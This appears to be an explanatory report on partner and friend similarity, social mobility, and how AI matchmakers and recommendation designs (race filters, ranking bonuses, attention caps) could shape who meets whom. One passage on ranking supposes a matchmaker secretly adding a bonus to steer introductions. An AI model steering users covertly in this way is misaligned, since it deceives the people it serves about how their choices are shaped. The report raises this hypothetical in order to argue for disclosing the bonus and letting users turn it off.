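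Collado and colleagues used in-laws to measure how similar partners are in these hidden advantages. They started from a random 35% of Swedes born between 1932 and 1967 and added their parents, siblings and children. They counted two people as partners if they had a child together, married or not. Then they traced chains of relatives, from a person to their partner, the partner's sibling, that sibling's partner and so on. The last column of the table shows the correlations we would expect if only schooling linked partners and siblings. Each is the correlation between partners multiplied by the correlation between siblings (about 0.41) once for each couple in the chain.

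| Relationship | Actual correlation in schooling | Expected from schooling alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.49 | — |
| Siblings | 0.38–0.43 | — |
| Siblings-in-law, linked by one couple | 0.28–0.30 | 0.20 |
| Siblings-in-law, linked by two couples | 0.15–0.18 | 0.04 |
| Siblings-in-law, linked by three couples | 0.08–0.10 | 0.01 |

People at the ends of the longest chains may never have met, yet their schooling is about ten times as similar as schooling alone would predict. To explain this, Collado and colleagues estimated that partners' hidden advantages have a correlation of about 0.75, roughly as high as that between siblings. A version of their model in which people chose partners only by schooling fitted poorly, predicting a correlation of 0.71 between partners' schooling when the actual figure was 0.49.

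The contrast is even greater for income. Partners' incomes had a correlation of only 0.12, but the underlying advantages that determine income had an estimated correlation of 0.80. That estimate is less certain because many women in these generations worked less than they could have, so their incomes are a poor guide to their earning potential. In a smaller sample from the Spanish region of Cantabria, partners' underlying advantages in education had an estimated correlation of about 0.9.

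Nobody has observed these hidden advantages directly, and the figure of 0.75 depends on the model. The model represents everything hidden as a single number per person and underestimates how similar the most distant in-laws are, so there may be several hidden traits that persist at different rates. But the slow decline in similarity across in-laws appears in the raw data and doesn't depend on the model.

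### Four centuries of English families

Clark (2023) estimated even higher persistence in *The inheritance of social status*, using family trees of 422,374 people with rare surnames in England, born between 1600 and 2022. The outcomes included occupation, literacy, higher education and house value. With each further step between relatives, their similarity fell to about 79% of its previous level. For recent house values, the correlation was 0.34 between siblings, 0.21 between first cousins and 0.08 between fourth cousins, whose common ancestor lived five generations earlier.

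The decline matches a formula for inherited traits that the geneticist Ronald Fisher derived in 1918:

correlation = h² × ((1 + m)/2)ⁿ

Here h² is heritability, the share of variation in the trait that comes from genes, n is the number of steps between the relatives, and m is the correlation between partners' genes for the trait. If h² is 0.7 and m is 0, fourth cousins, who are nine steps apart, have a correlation of 0.001. For similarity to fall to 79% of its previous value at each step, m has to be about 0.57, which gives fourth cousins a correlation of 0.08.

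Clark cites marriage records as evidence of strong sorting. Among men who married in England and Wales between 1980 and 2021, occupational status had a correlation of 0.34 with their fathers' status and 0.275 with their fathers-in-law's. If men resemble their fathers-in-law only because they resemble their wives, and women resemble their fathers as much as men resemble theirs, then the correlation between husband and wife is the second figure divided by the first, or about 0.81. The ratios for marriages as far back as 1837 are similar.

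Clark acknowledges that the data show only that social status passes down families in a way that looks genetic, not that genes cause it. Two of Clark's tests support a genetic explanation: mothers and fathers seem to matter equally for most outcomes, and sons whose fathers died early resembled their fathers almost as much as other sons did. Wealth is an exception, because a paternal grandfather's wealth predicts a grandchild's wealth three times as well as a maternal grandfather's does. Wealth also persists even more strongly, at about 0.85 per generation.

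Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalyzed Clark's data and rejected the genetic interpretation. Families pass on money, homes and knowledge as well as genes, and closer relatives share more of all of them. Kinds of relatives whose fathers were more alike in wealth were also more alike in occupation, with a correlation of 0.91. Fisher's formula fits whatever parents transmit, so what Clark calls heritability could reflect a mix of genes, wealth and upbringing. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) similarly criticizes Clark for leaving out cultural transmission. The data on sons who lost their fathers don't rule out these other influences, because a son could still inherit his father's money and grow up with a mother from a similar background.

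Benning and colleagues also dispute Clark's claim that social mobility has not changed. When they used only one pair of relatives from each surname, the similarity between parents and children generally fell over time. In Clark's own marriage records, the correlation between grooms' and fathers' occupations fell from 0.63 in 1837–1859 to 0.34 in 1980–2021. Clark's model could explain this if occupation had become a poorer indicator of underlying status, but that is hard to check.

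The estimates for distant cousins are also fragile. One used 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins drawn from only 1,878 different people. Correcting for this raised the correlations between distant cousins, which on its own would suggest even slower decline. The English data are therefore good evidence that status persists for many generations, but much weaker evidence for one constant rate or for a genetic cause.

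### Why the cause changes the forecast

The genetic interpretation affects how much a matchmaker could change. In a purely genetic model, b is 1 because children's genetic values equal, on average, the mean of their parents' values. But Clark's figure of 0.79 would also fit a model with social transmission in which b is 0.88 and the correlation between partners is 0.8. The table uses the simple model to compare the effects of a 0.1 rise in m.

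| Evidence | b | m now | Rise in long-run standard deviation | Parent–child correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, United States (Kremer) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Hidden advantages, Sweden (Collado and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.8% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Underlying status, England, social transmission | 0.88 | 0.8 | 7% | 0.79 → 0.84 |
| Underlying status, England, genetic transmission (Clark) | 1 | 0.57 | 14% | 0.79 → 0.84 |

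The Swedish row uses the estimate for sons; persistence was somewhat lower for daughters. The last three rows concern underlying advantages. Actual outcomes, such as schooling or house values, would spread out less because luck also affects them.

Separating the effects of genes and upbringing is difficult even with better data. Van Hootegem and colleagues (2025) note in *Social origins and socioeconomic outcomes* that estimates of genetic and social transmission differ substantially between datasets, measures and methods. Collado and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing blood relatives with in-laws, and estimated that genes explain only about 7% of the variation in schooling. They also cite estimates of 11–13% from studies of DNA and 30–40% from studies of twins and adoptees.

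In the Swedish data, a purely genetic model predicted the similarity of close relatives very well but failed for distant in-laws. Its average error across all relationships used was 24%, compared with 2.5% for the model that allowed for hidden advantages of any kind. This is a problem for Clark's interpretation, which he tested only on blood relatives.

But Collado and colleagues also estimated almost no correlation (0.025) between partners' genes for schooling, and studies of DNA contradict this. In *Modeling assortative mating and genetic similarities between partners, siblings, and in-laws* (2022), Torvik and co-authors estimated a correlation of 0.37 for Norwegian partners. Clark cites a 2017 study to support a genetic correlation of 0.65, while Collado and colleagues cite the same study to support one of at most 0.06.

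The Norwegian estimate deserves more weight, because Collado and colleagues had no genetic data and assumed that people do not choose partners directly for genetic traits. Partners could still be genetically similar for social reasons. For example, people who choose partners from educated families will also tend to choose people with genes linked to education.

### Genetic effects of similar partners

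Partner similarity makes people vary more in any heritable trait. A child's genetic value is the average of the parents' values plus the luck of which genes the child receives. For a trait that many genes affect slightly, that luck has half the variance that the population would have under random pairing. Setting b to 1 in the simple model then gives:

long-run genetic variance = variance under random pairing ÷ (1 − m)

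Compared with random pairing, the genetic standard deviation for schooling would be about 26% higher with the Norwegian estimate of 0.37 and only about 1% higher with the Swedish estimate of 0.025. The Norwegian results are consistent with the theory. If the genetic correlation between partners is 0.37, it should be (1 + 0.37)/2 ≈ 0.69 between siblings and 0.69 × 0.37 ≈ 0.25 between siblings-in-law. The study estimated 0.68 and 0.25.

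Similar partners also complicate studies that look for the effects of particular genes. Suppose that two genetic variants each add one month of schooling. If educated people tend to have children with each other, a child who gets the first variant from the mother is more likely than average to get the second from the father. People with the first variant will then average more than one extra month of schooling, so simply comparing them with people who lack it will exaggerate its effect.

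Partner choice can also link different traits genetically. If tall people often have children with educated people, their children will tend to inherit genetic variants for both height and schooling. A researcher might then conclude that the same genes affect both traits, even if only the parents' choice of partner links them. Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's variants each sibling inherits.

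Ordinary family studies can also produce wrong estimates. Collado and colleagues describe a study of human lifespan that used family trees from Ancestry.com. Its estimates of heritability from close relatives agreed with earlier work. Data on more distant relatives showed that partners were much more alike in lifespan than researchers had assumed, and that genes mattered much less.

According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025), partners are more alike in genes linked to education than the similarity in their schooling would predict. This might be because people choose partners for more heritable traits, such as intelligence, or for characteristics of the partner's family, or because the estimated effects of the genes are inaccurate.

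### What an AI matchmaker could do to hidden similarity

No study has measured how AI matchmaking affects the next generation, so any estimate has to be inferred from these models. The Swedish results suggest that filtering by education alone could make partners less alike in hidden advantages. Those advantages explain up to 45% of the variation in schooling, so their correlation with schooling is roughly 0.7. If a matchmaker paired people exactly by schooling and otherwise at random, the correlation between partners' hidden advantages would be about 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5. The current correlation is much higher, at 0.75, because people already respond to much more than a degree when they choose a partner.

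An AI matchmaker could also take more into account. In a half-hour conversation, it could pick up a user's vocabulary, accent and ambitions, and perhaps what their parents did for a living. To make partners more alike in hidden advantages than they are now, it would have to pair people exactly on a measure that correlated with those advantages at above about 0.87 (0.87² ≈ 0.75). No one knows whether any system can measure them that well. With a correlation of 0.95, m would rise to about 0.9. In the Swedish case, the parent–child correlation in hidden advantages would then rise from 0.58 to 0.63, and the standard deviation of those advantages would eventually rise by about 3%.

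A matchmaker could pair people from similar families even if users never asked for that. Someone might ask for a person who is ambitious and easy to talk to, and the matchmaker might find that people with similar vocabularies enjoy each other's company. Matching on vocabulary would serve the user faithfully, but it would also sort people by the homes they grew up in. Alternatively, the matchmaker might learn that a user gets on well with people from many backgrounds and introduce them to people they would never otherwise have met.

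Matching people across a wider area would probably change little on its own. When Collado and colleagues replaced each relative with a random person of the same age from the same municipality, the similarity in schooling almost disappeared. Where people lived accounted for less than 5% of the similarity on average.

Because partners are already so alike in hidden advantages, a matchmaker has more room to reduce the similarity than to increase it. If a third of Swedish parents met through a matchmaker that paired them perfectly by hidden advantages, the standard deviation of those advantages would eventually rise by about 1.5%. If the matchmaker instead paired those parents without regard to background, the standard deviation would eventually fall by about 4%.

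If Clark's genetic interpretation were right, perfect matching on underlying status for a third of parents would have a larger long-run effect, raising the standard deviation by about 6%. The rise among the first generation of children would be only about 1%, much the same as in the Swedish case, so most of the difference between the two forecasts would appear in later generations.

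## Friendship, professional contacts and opportunity

Money and opportunity also pass between friends and colleagues, who share job leads, advice and ambitions. Software increasingly determines who gets introduced to whom. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) describes how homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate, shapes these ties as well as marriage.

### Services that introduce friends and contacts

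Timeleft and 222 are among a growing number of apps that help people make friends in person, sometimes for a monthly fee, according to WKU Public Radio's *Apps like Timeleft and 222 promise to introduce you to real-life friends* (2026). Chaddah (2026), in *Would you pay for an algorithm to pick your friends?*, describes paid social clubs that match people by interests, lifestyle and profession. An algorithm then typically decides which events each member should attend. Zeeën, which launched in the United States in October 2026, is for networking as well as friendship. It shows users' shared interests and lists profiles from nearest to farthest, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Zeeën launches US app to help people find nearby friends*.

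LinkedIn has long used machine learning to suggest people its members may know. A system that interviews its users, as Known does for dating, could look for mentors or co-founders for them.

### Friends by choice and by circumstance

Friends, like couples, can be similar because of preference, opportunity or both. If 80% of the staff in an office are graduates, about 80% of the friends a graduate makes there at random will also be graduates. Sociologists call this induced homophily. If 90% of the graduate's friends there are graduates, the extra ten percentage points are choice homophily.

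Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, tried to separate the two using a year of email records from 30,396 students and staff at an American university. They counted two people as connected if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. They scored every pair from 0 to 6 by the number of traits they shared: gender, age, status at the university, field, year of study, and whether they came from the United States. The table shows how much similarity raised the odds of a new connection. The last column, calculated from their estimates, compares pairs who shared all six traits with pairs who shared none.

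| Pairs compared | Increase in odds per shared trait | All six traits compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.89 times | 46 times |
| Pairs with a mutual acquaintance | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| Pairs who belonged to the same group | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| Pairs at least five steps apart in the network | 2.02 times | 68 times |

Similar people were far more likely to connect, but mostly because they already had friends or groups in common. Within a shared group, similarity hardly mattered. (The records didn't list most groups, so Kossinets and Watts inferred them from mass emails that two people had both received.)

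But people also choose their groups. Among pairs who shared no group in the fall, each trait they had in common multiplied their odds of sharing one in the spring by 2.6, so some of what looks like circumstance may reflect earlier choices. Kossinets and Watts speculate that the effect of even a weak preference for similar people could build up over time, as similar friends introduce each other to more similar friends. But Jackson, Nei and Snowberg followed student networks and found that homophily by gender and ethnicity stayed roughly constant as the number of connections grew, so this build-up is not inevitable.

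The last row of the table matters most for AI matchmaking. People that far apart in a network rarely meet, but when they do connect, they tend to be very similar. A service that introduces strangers could create many more such ties, giving people's preference for similarity more influence than it has in an office or a classroom. The email data didn't include class or race, so they can't show how strong that influence would be for either.

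### How job leads widen a gap

Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like them, can widen an existing gap between groups. *When do social networks increase inequality* gives three conditions for this: something helps people get ahead, it is more useful or less risky for people whose contacts already have it, and networks are segregated by a trait linked to whether people have it.

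Job referrals can meet all three conditions. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 25% of A and 15% of B would get good jobs without help from contacts. Contacts with good jobs pass on leads, so when the share of a person's contacts with good jobs rises by one percentage point, that person's own chance of getting one rises by half a point.

If everyone's contacts come equally from both groups, 45% of A and 35% of B end up with good jobs. Everyone then has the same share of well-employed contacts, 40%, which adds 20 points to each group. Now suppose that 90% of people's contacts come from their own group. Among A's contacts, 44% have good jobs, compared with 36% of B's. The next round of hiring therefore brings A to 47% and B to 33%, which makes their contacts still more unequal. The gap settles at:

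gap = gap without contacts ÷ (1 − k × (2h − 1))

Here h is the share of contacts from one's own group and k is the strength of the contacts' help, 0.5 in this example.

| Contacts from own group | Good jobs in A | Good jobs in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| 70% | 46% | 34% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 48% | 32% | 17 points |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The total number of good jobs is the same in every row, so segregated contacts only change who gets them.

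DiMaggio and Garip (2011), in *How Network Externalities Can Exacerbate Intergroup Inequality*, developed this argument for anything that becomes more useful as one's contacts adopt it. They simulated the spread of internet use among people from a 2002 American survey. In one version, how much someone would pay for internet access depended on how many of their contacts had it. Garip and Molina (2020) report that the more people's contacts resembled them, the further adoption diverged by income, education and race.

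But in that population, traits such as income and education already tended to go together. In *Network diffusion under homophily and consolidation*, Zhao and Garip (2021) varied how closely traits were linked. When the links were weak, homophily did not necessarily widen gaps and could even narrow them, because friends who were alike in one way often differed in others. The effect of a service that matches people by interests therefore depends on how closely those interests follow class.

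### Friendship across class

*Social capital I* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of friendship and class, used data on 21 billion friendships among 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, about 84% of the country's population in that age range. An algorithm estimated each person's socioeconomic status from 22 pieces of information, such as their education, neighborhood and phone model. On average, 38.8% of the friends of people with below-median status had above-median status, compared with 70.6% for people with above-median status.

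The researchers define an area's economic connectedness as:

share of lower-status residents' friends who have above-median status ÷ 50%

Nationally, this is 38.8 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.78. A value of 1 means that lower-status people have as many higher-status friends as lower-status ones.

Across counties, economic connectedness was strongly correlated (0.65) with upward mobility, measured by the adult incomes of children from poorer families. In Minneapolis, where 49% of lower-status people's friends had higher status, children from low-income families reached the 43rd percentile of household income on average. In Indianapolis, where the share was 32%, they reached the 34th. Volunteering and the tightness of friendship circles had much weaker links with mobility.

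This correlation does not by itself show that friendships raise incomes, since people who rise out of poverty may keep their old friends and so create friendships across class. To check this, the researchers looked at friendships from high school, before most people start their careers, and still found a correlation of 0.44. Families in well-connected counties might also differ from other families, but children who moved to such counties when young did better than those who moved when older, which suggests that the places themselves help. Chetty and colleagues estimate that lower-status children would earn about 20% more as adults if they grew up in counties as well connected as the average higher-status child's.

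That estimate describes the effect of growing up in a different place, where the schools or other institutions may also be better. Economic connectedness still predicted mobility after the researchers accounted for local incomes, segregation and several other factors, but something they didn't measure could explain part of the link. The study also doesn't show whether making a richer friend through an app at 30 would raise a person's earnings or their children's.

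### Exposure and friending bias

In a companion paper, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, divided the causes of class separation into exposure and friending bias. Exposure depends on how many higher-status people belong to the same schools, workplaces and other groups. Friending bias measures how far people fall short of befriending them in proportion to their numbers:

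higher-status share of friends = higher-status share of group × (1 − friending bias)

For lower-status people, the average friending bias was 0.17 in neighborhoods and −0.03 in religious groups. If half of a group had higher status, they would make up about 42% of the friends a lower-status person made there if the group was a neighborhood, and 52% if it was a congregation. The same churchgoers showed more bias in other settings, so the low figure isn't only due to unusually open people going to church. Bias also tended to be lower in smaller groups.

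The researchers then calculated how lower-status people's share of higher-status friends would change if they had the same opportunities and friendship patterns as higher-status people. Making friends in the same kinds of settings would close 12% of the gap between the two groups. Equal exposure to higher-status people within those settings would close another 42%, and equal friending bias would close the remaining 46%.

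The last figure may be consistent with Kossinets and Watts's finding that similarity barely mattered within groups, because their groups were probably much smaller than the whole schools and postal areas in the Facebook study. Two students at one large school may never share a class, so friending bias includes differences in opportunity as well as preference. Chetty and colleagues themselves caution against reading it as a measure of what people want.

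Exposure clearly has some effect of its own. When a school's year group happened to include 10 percentage points more students from the top fifth by family status, the share of bottom-fifth students' friends who came from the top fifth rose by 8.9 points on average. The increase was smaller in schools with more friending bias.

### LinkedIn's experiments with suggested contacts

LinkedIn has shown experimentally that recommendations can change people's networks and careers. In 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its algorithm for suggesting contacts. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, or connections to people with whom they had few contacts in common, than others did. The 2019 experiment covered about 2 billion new connections and 600,000 new jobs.

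The researchers counted a job move through a tie when someone joined a company at least a year after a contact had started there, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Using the random variation, they found that moderately weak ties helped most. The chance of a move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten and then fell. Ties between people who seldom messaged each other also led to more moves than ties between people who often did. Ordinary comparisons had instead suggested that strong ties led to more moves.

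The reversal is a reason for caution about the Facebook correlations too, since even enormous datasets can be misleading when people choose their own contacts. One possible reason for the reversal is that people with many mutual contacts often work in the same field, so they might join the same companies without helping each other.

The experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything yet available for AI matchmaking, but they don't show that contacts made referrals. They also don't show that better suggestions created more jobs overall, because a member's new job might otherwise have gone to someone else. And weak ties don't necessarily cross class lines. Two lawyers in different cities may have no contacts in common and still come from similar families.

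### Suggested contacts and minorities

LinkedIn's algorithm predicted whether a member would send an invitation, whether the other person would accept, and how much the two would interact. The number of mutual contacts was one of its most important inputs. This makes sense because people often want to connect with friends of friends, but it can make a minority less visible.

Suppose a network has 800 people in a majority and 200 in a minority, and everyone has 30 friends. Minority members make up 20% of the network but only 10% of majority members' friends. For the friendships to add up, 60% of minority members' own friends must then belong to the minority. If the service suggests friends of friends at random, the share of minority members among a majority member's suggestions is:

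0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 15%

The suggestions are more mixed than the majority member's current friends. But if the service suggests only people with at least four mutual friends, the minority share drops to about 7%, assuming that mutual friendships are otherwise random. On average, majority members have only somewhat more mutual friends with each other (about 0.96) than with minority members (0.68), but a high cutoff magnifies the difference.

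An AI that looked beyond existing contacts could avoid this problem by suggesting people who have the right skills or interests but no mutual friends with the user.

### Matching friends by interests

To see whether an AI that introduces friends by their stated interests would bring the classes together, suppose half of a city's people have higher status and half have lower status. The service asks yes-or-no questions about interests, and 60% of higher-status people and 40% of lower-status people say yes to each. The table shows what happens if the service pairs people who give the same answers, assuming that one interest doesn't predict another among people of the same status.

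| Questions on which both people must agree | Higher-status share of lower-status people's matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 39% |
| 10 | 35% |

The current national share is 38.8%. Matching on one or two interests would therefore give people more contact across class than they have now, but requiring agreement on ten would give them less, even though each interest is only weakly related to class. A long AI interview could easily cover ten interests. Matching by profession, as some of the clubs Chaddah describes do, could separate people much faster.

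Contact across class also depends on who uses the service. A monthly fee may keep poorer people out. Listing the nearest profiles first, as Zeeën does, would tend to reproduce the segregation of neighborhoods. The lowest-status people already make about four times as large a share of their friends in their neighborhoods as the highest-status people do. A service that drew on a whole city, charged little and matched people on a few interests would probably increase contact across class. Small groups that met repeatedly might help turn introductions into friendships, since friending bias tends to be lower in small groups.

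The overall effect would be modest at first. If a tenth of lower-status people's friends came from a service that matched on one interest, the higher-status share of all their friends would rise only from 38.8% to 39.7%. In the Facebook data, children from poorer families who grow up in counties where this share is that much higher rank about 0.3 percentiles higher in income as adults. The service would produce that gain only if the whole correlation were causal and if friendships that adults make through an app helped children as much as growing up in a better-connected place does.

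## What a matchmaker can change and what it costs users

Two matchmakers with the same users can produce different couples, depending on which traits users can filter by, what the matchmaker assumes when a user states no preference, whom it proposes first and how much attention popular people get. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) argued that such design choices can reduce racial bias in dating without taking decisions away from users. They examined the 25 top-grossing dating apps in Apple's store, according to HuffPost (2018). Lefkowitz (2018) summarizes their advice to the companies: let users describe themselves in categories other than race, post inclusive messages, and write algorithms that don't discriminate. Other researchers have since tested similar ideas in simulations and on real users.

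### Removing the race filter

In *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) simulated a dating site whose users each belong to one of two races and have at least four other traits. Users want a partner who is like them on some traits, including race, and who ranks as high as possible on others. Some traits can appear in a profile, while others, such as a sense of humor, emerge only when people meet.

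The simulation starts with 300 users and adds four a day for 2,000 days. Users filter by whichever trait matters most to them, look through up to 30 profiles or messages a day, and decide whether to write, reply or stay with a current partner. A good experience with someone of the same race makes race matter more to a user, and users gradually adopt the norms of the people around them. Users who have too many failed searches or relationships leave.

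The table shows the average results of changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the site | Interracial share of long-term couples |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Filters also show people who left the trait blank | 13.9% |
| The site promotes a norm of ignoring race | About 14.5% |
| Users cannot filter by race | 18.3% |

Changes made together helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Letting users filter by more traits added two or three percentage points, but only if profiles showed those traits and people wanted a partner similar to themselves in those respects.

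Removing the race filter had the largest effect, but it also reduced the total number of long-term couples by almost 20%. Per 100 couples that formed with the filter, interracial couples rose from about 10.5 to 14.6, while same-race couples fell from 89.5 to about 65. Only about half of the rise in the interracial share therefore came from additional interracial couples, and the rest came from same-race couples that never formed. Showing users profiles with a trait left blank was gentler on them. It even reduced the number who gave up searching, because strict filters had hidden many suitable people with incomplete profiles.

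These numbers depend on the rules of an invented society, including how soon frustrated users leave. Ionescu and colleagues also left out matching algorithms, the main part of an AI matchmaker. Hwang and colleagues' survey of real relationships suggests that race filters matter mainly to people with strong preferences in thinly populated states.

### When a user states no preference

Most online daters in that survey had never filtered by race, so a service's default assumption affects many more people than the filter does.

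A matchmaker can infer the missing preference from the choices of similar users. *Dating through the Filters* examines this method, called collaborative filtering. Suppose Ana has liked the same profiles as 50 other women, and those women usually skip Asian men. The system will show Ana few Asian men, although she has never turned one down. She then has little chance to show that the prediction was wrong. *Not Just a Preference* (Ma and Gajos, 2022) notes that the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel reportedly recommended people of the same race to users who had stated no racial preference.

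The service could instead treat a blank as openness to everyone. Users who have a preference but didn't state it will then get introductions they don't want, and people from small groups will rarely meet each other. Asking everyone would avoid guessing, but the question may lead people to consider a trait they would otherwise have ignored. Hutson (2019), in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*, wrote that platforms "cannot remain neutral". That is clearly right in this narrow sense, because inferring a preference, asking about it and leaving it out each produce different introductions.

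The order in which users see information can also affect whom they choose. Ma and Gajos had 1,907 volunteers choose among fictitious profiles on a mock dating site. They paired Black and white profiles that fitted a volunteer's stated preferences equally well and scored each pair 1 if the volunteer chose only the white profile, −1 if only the Black one, and 0 otherwise. Among volunteers who said race had not been an important factor, the average score was 0.043 when the photo came first and 0.012 when they read the person's answers to questions before seeing the name and photo.

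That is a difference of about three choices per 100 pairs. The effect was measured on real people, but they were not choosing anyone they could meet, and more than half had never used a dating site. Still, the change helped people act on their stated preferences without taking anyone off their list. An AI matchmaker could easily do the same by describing a person before showing a photo.

### Changing the order of candidates

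A service that suggests one person at a time has to choose whom to suggest first. Suppose the best candidate from Ana's own group has a 0.30 predicted chance of mutual interest, and the best candidate from another group has a 0.28 chance. A matchmaker that follows the predictions suggests the candidate from her own group first. If it adds a bonus of 0.03 to candidates from other groups, the candidate from the other group scores 0.31, and the matchmaker suggests that person first.

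The bonus changes the order but not the chance that the two will like each other, so Ana gets an introduction with a 0.02 lower chance of mutual interest. Over 50 such introductions, she could expect 14 cases of mutual interest instead of 15. She would need about 3.6 introductions on average to get one, instead of 3.3.

This is close to breaking a tie. The bonus can lower Ana's chance of mutual interest by at most 0.03 per introduction, because a candidate who trails by more than that stays behind. But a bonus of 0.20 could put someone with a 0.12 chance ahead of someone with a 0.30 chance, and Ana would then need more than eight introductions, on average, for one case of mutual interest. That would override her preferences. A bonus of any size would also override them if she had asked to meet only people from her own group.

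Small bonuses can still add up across a population. Suppose the gap between the best same-group candidate and the best candidate from another group is spread evenly across users from −0.10 to 0.20. Without a bonus, a third of introductions cross group lines. With a bonus of 0.03, about 43% do. The bonus changes one introduction in ten, with an average loss of 0.015 for each one changed, or 0.0015 across all introductions. But this works only where people are nearly indifferent between the two candidates. If everyone has a stronger preference for their own group, so that the gap runs from 0.05 to 0.25, the same bonus changes nothing.

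The calculation also assumes that only mutual interest matters. Ana might like both candidates equally on a first date but expect an easier marriage with someone who shares her religion. A matchmaker that added the bonus secretly would have a hidden aim, so it would no longer be individually aligned. To stay aligned, it would have to tell users about the bonus and let them turn it off. That would still leave open whether it should steer people at all.

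### Spreading attention

Ranking candidates one user at a time can also send too many people to the same few popular users. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studied this on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service where men usually send the first like. For each pair, the service predicts the probability that each will log in, that the man will like the woman and that she will like him back. Multiplying these four probabilities gives the chance of a mutual like, which lets the two exchange messages.

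The researchers assumed that a woman with several mutual likes in a day seriously pursues only one. If she expects μ mutual likes, the chance that she pursues anyone is:

1 − e^(−μ)

If one woman expects three mutual likes and another expects none, they will pursue about 0.95 men in total. If each expects 1.5, they will pursue about 1.55, even though the total number of mutual likes is the same.

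Sekiya and colleagues therefore capped each woman's expected mutual likes at 1.5 a day. They simulated the change with CoupLink's predictions, then introduced it for two weeks in January 2026 in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, while two other regions kept the old system. In the table, "pursued" likes are those that count under the one-per-day assumption. The last column shows how users' actual behavior changed relative to the other two regions.

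| Daily outcome | Old system, simulated | With cap, simulated | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual likes per man | 0.118 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pursued mutual likes per man | 0.058 | 0.062 | +0.002 |
| Men with at least one mutual like | 4.9% | 4.0% | −0.1 points |
| Women with at least one mutual like | 8.6% | 9.3% | +0.3 points |

In the simulation, the cap helped women but left fewer men with any mutual like. In the real test, women received more likes, but none of the four changes in the table was statistically significant. Messaging fell slightly, if it changed at all. The significance tests are also unreliable because only one region was treated.

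The results looked better when the researchers excluded the most sought-after 0.1% of women, who had received 4.6% of all recommendations and seldom exchanged messages with their matches. The remaining women's chance of a mutual like rose by about half a percentage point, though messaging still didn't improve. But this analysis leaves out the women who were meant to receive less attention under the cap. The experiment shows that a service can redistribute attention, but it gives much weaker evidence that doing so helps people find partners.

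An earlier experiment in Taiwan was more encouraging. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, randomly assigned users of a dating platform to a recommender based on an economic model of marriage or to one of two comparison groups. The new system recommended "suitable" people instead of the most attractive ones. It showed a wider range of women and left no "superstar" users with very large numbers of recommendations, according to NTU Highlights' *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023). It also produced at least 20% more matches than either comparison group. These were matches on an app, so we can't tell from them how many couples formed.

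Tomita, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets*, used the same kind of economic model to rank candidates for each user individually. In its simplest form, the score for a pair is:

score = e^((p₁ + p₂)/2) × √u₁ × √u₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two people's predicted interest in each other, and u₁ and u₂ are their chances of staying unmatched in the model. Popular people have a low u, which moves them down other users' lists. Suppose Ben and Ana's predicted interest in each other adds up to 1.2, and Ana's u is 0.04. For Ben and Beth, the sum is 1.0, and Beth's u is 0.09. Leaving out Ben's own u, which is the same in both cases, Ana scores 0.36 and Beth 0.49, so Ben sees Beth first.

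In simulated markets where people partly agreed on who was desirable, this method produced more matches than ranking by mutual interest alone. When tastes varied widely, it made little difference, because people weren't competing for the same partners.

A study led by Musa Eren Celdir found that a hypothetical app giving every user equal visibility would produce fewer matches and less revenue, ZME Science reports. Popular users help create matches as long as they don't become too selective, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In the CoupLink simulations, a loose cap that affected only a few women also worked best.

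Spreading attention more evenly does not necessarily mix social groups. When places on a popular woman's list are limited, the CoupLink method gives them to the men with the best chance of a mutual like, who are probably popular themselves. Couples could then become more alike in desirability even as more women receive attention, though none of these studies measured this.

Telling users who is interested in them may lead to matches between less similar people. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a platform where users normally incur a cost to learn whether a potential partner likes them. When users got this information for free, they matched with people less similar to themselves. One plausible reason is that people give someone unexpected a chance once they know that person is interested. An AI matchmaker that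 proposes a pair only when it expects both to agree gives users a similar signal.

### Getting around the design

Users can often act indirectly on a preference that a service won't let them filter by. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, removing the race filter had less effect when other traits revealed race, because users could filter by those instead. On a real service, neighborhood, language or taste in music might stand in for race. A conversational matchmaker makes such workarounds easier, since a user can ask for someone who would "fit in with my family" and leave the system to infer what that means.

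People can also leave a site that removes race filters. Global Dating Insights contrasts such sites with WhiteMenBlackWomenMeet.com, which exists to match people by race. A personal agent that searched several services could apply any filter its user wanted, even if the services didn't allow it. Evasion is therefore a serious problem for bans, but much less of one for tie-breaking, because users would gain little by avoiding it.

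### Filters as protection

A filter that lets some people exclude a minority can also help members of that minority find each other. Ma and Gajos cite research in which some Black people said they preferred Black partners to avoid racism from others. Ionescu and colleagues accept that members of oppressed groups may have good reasons to want a partner of their own race. In Hwang and colleagues' survey, Black users were more likely than white users to have used a race filter.

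Removing the filter is also harder on a minority, because its members have to look through many more profiles to find one another. A rule that applies equally to everyone would therefore put most of the extra searching on the people with the fewest alternatives.

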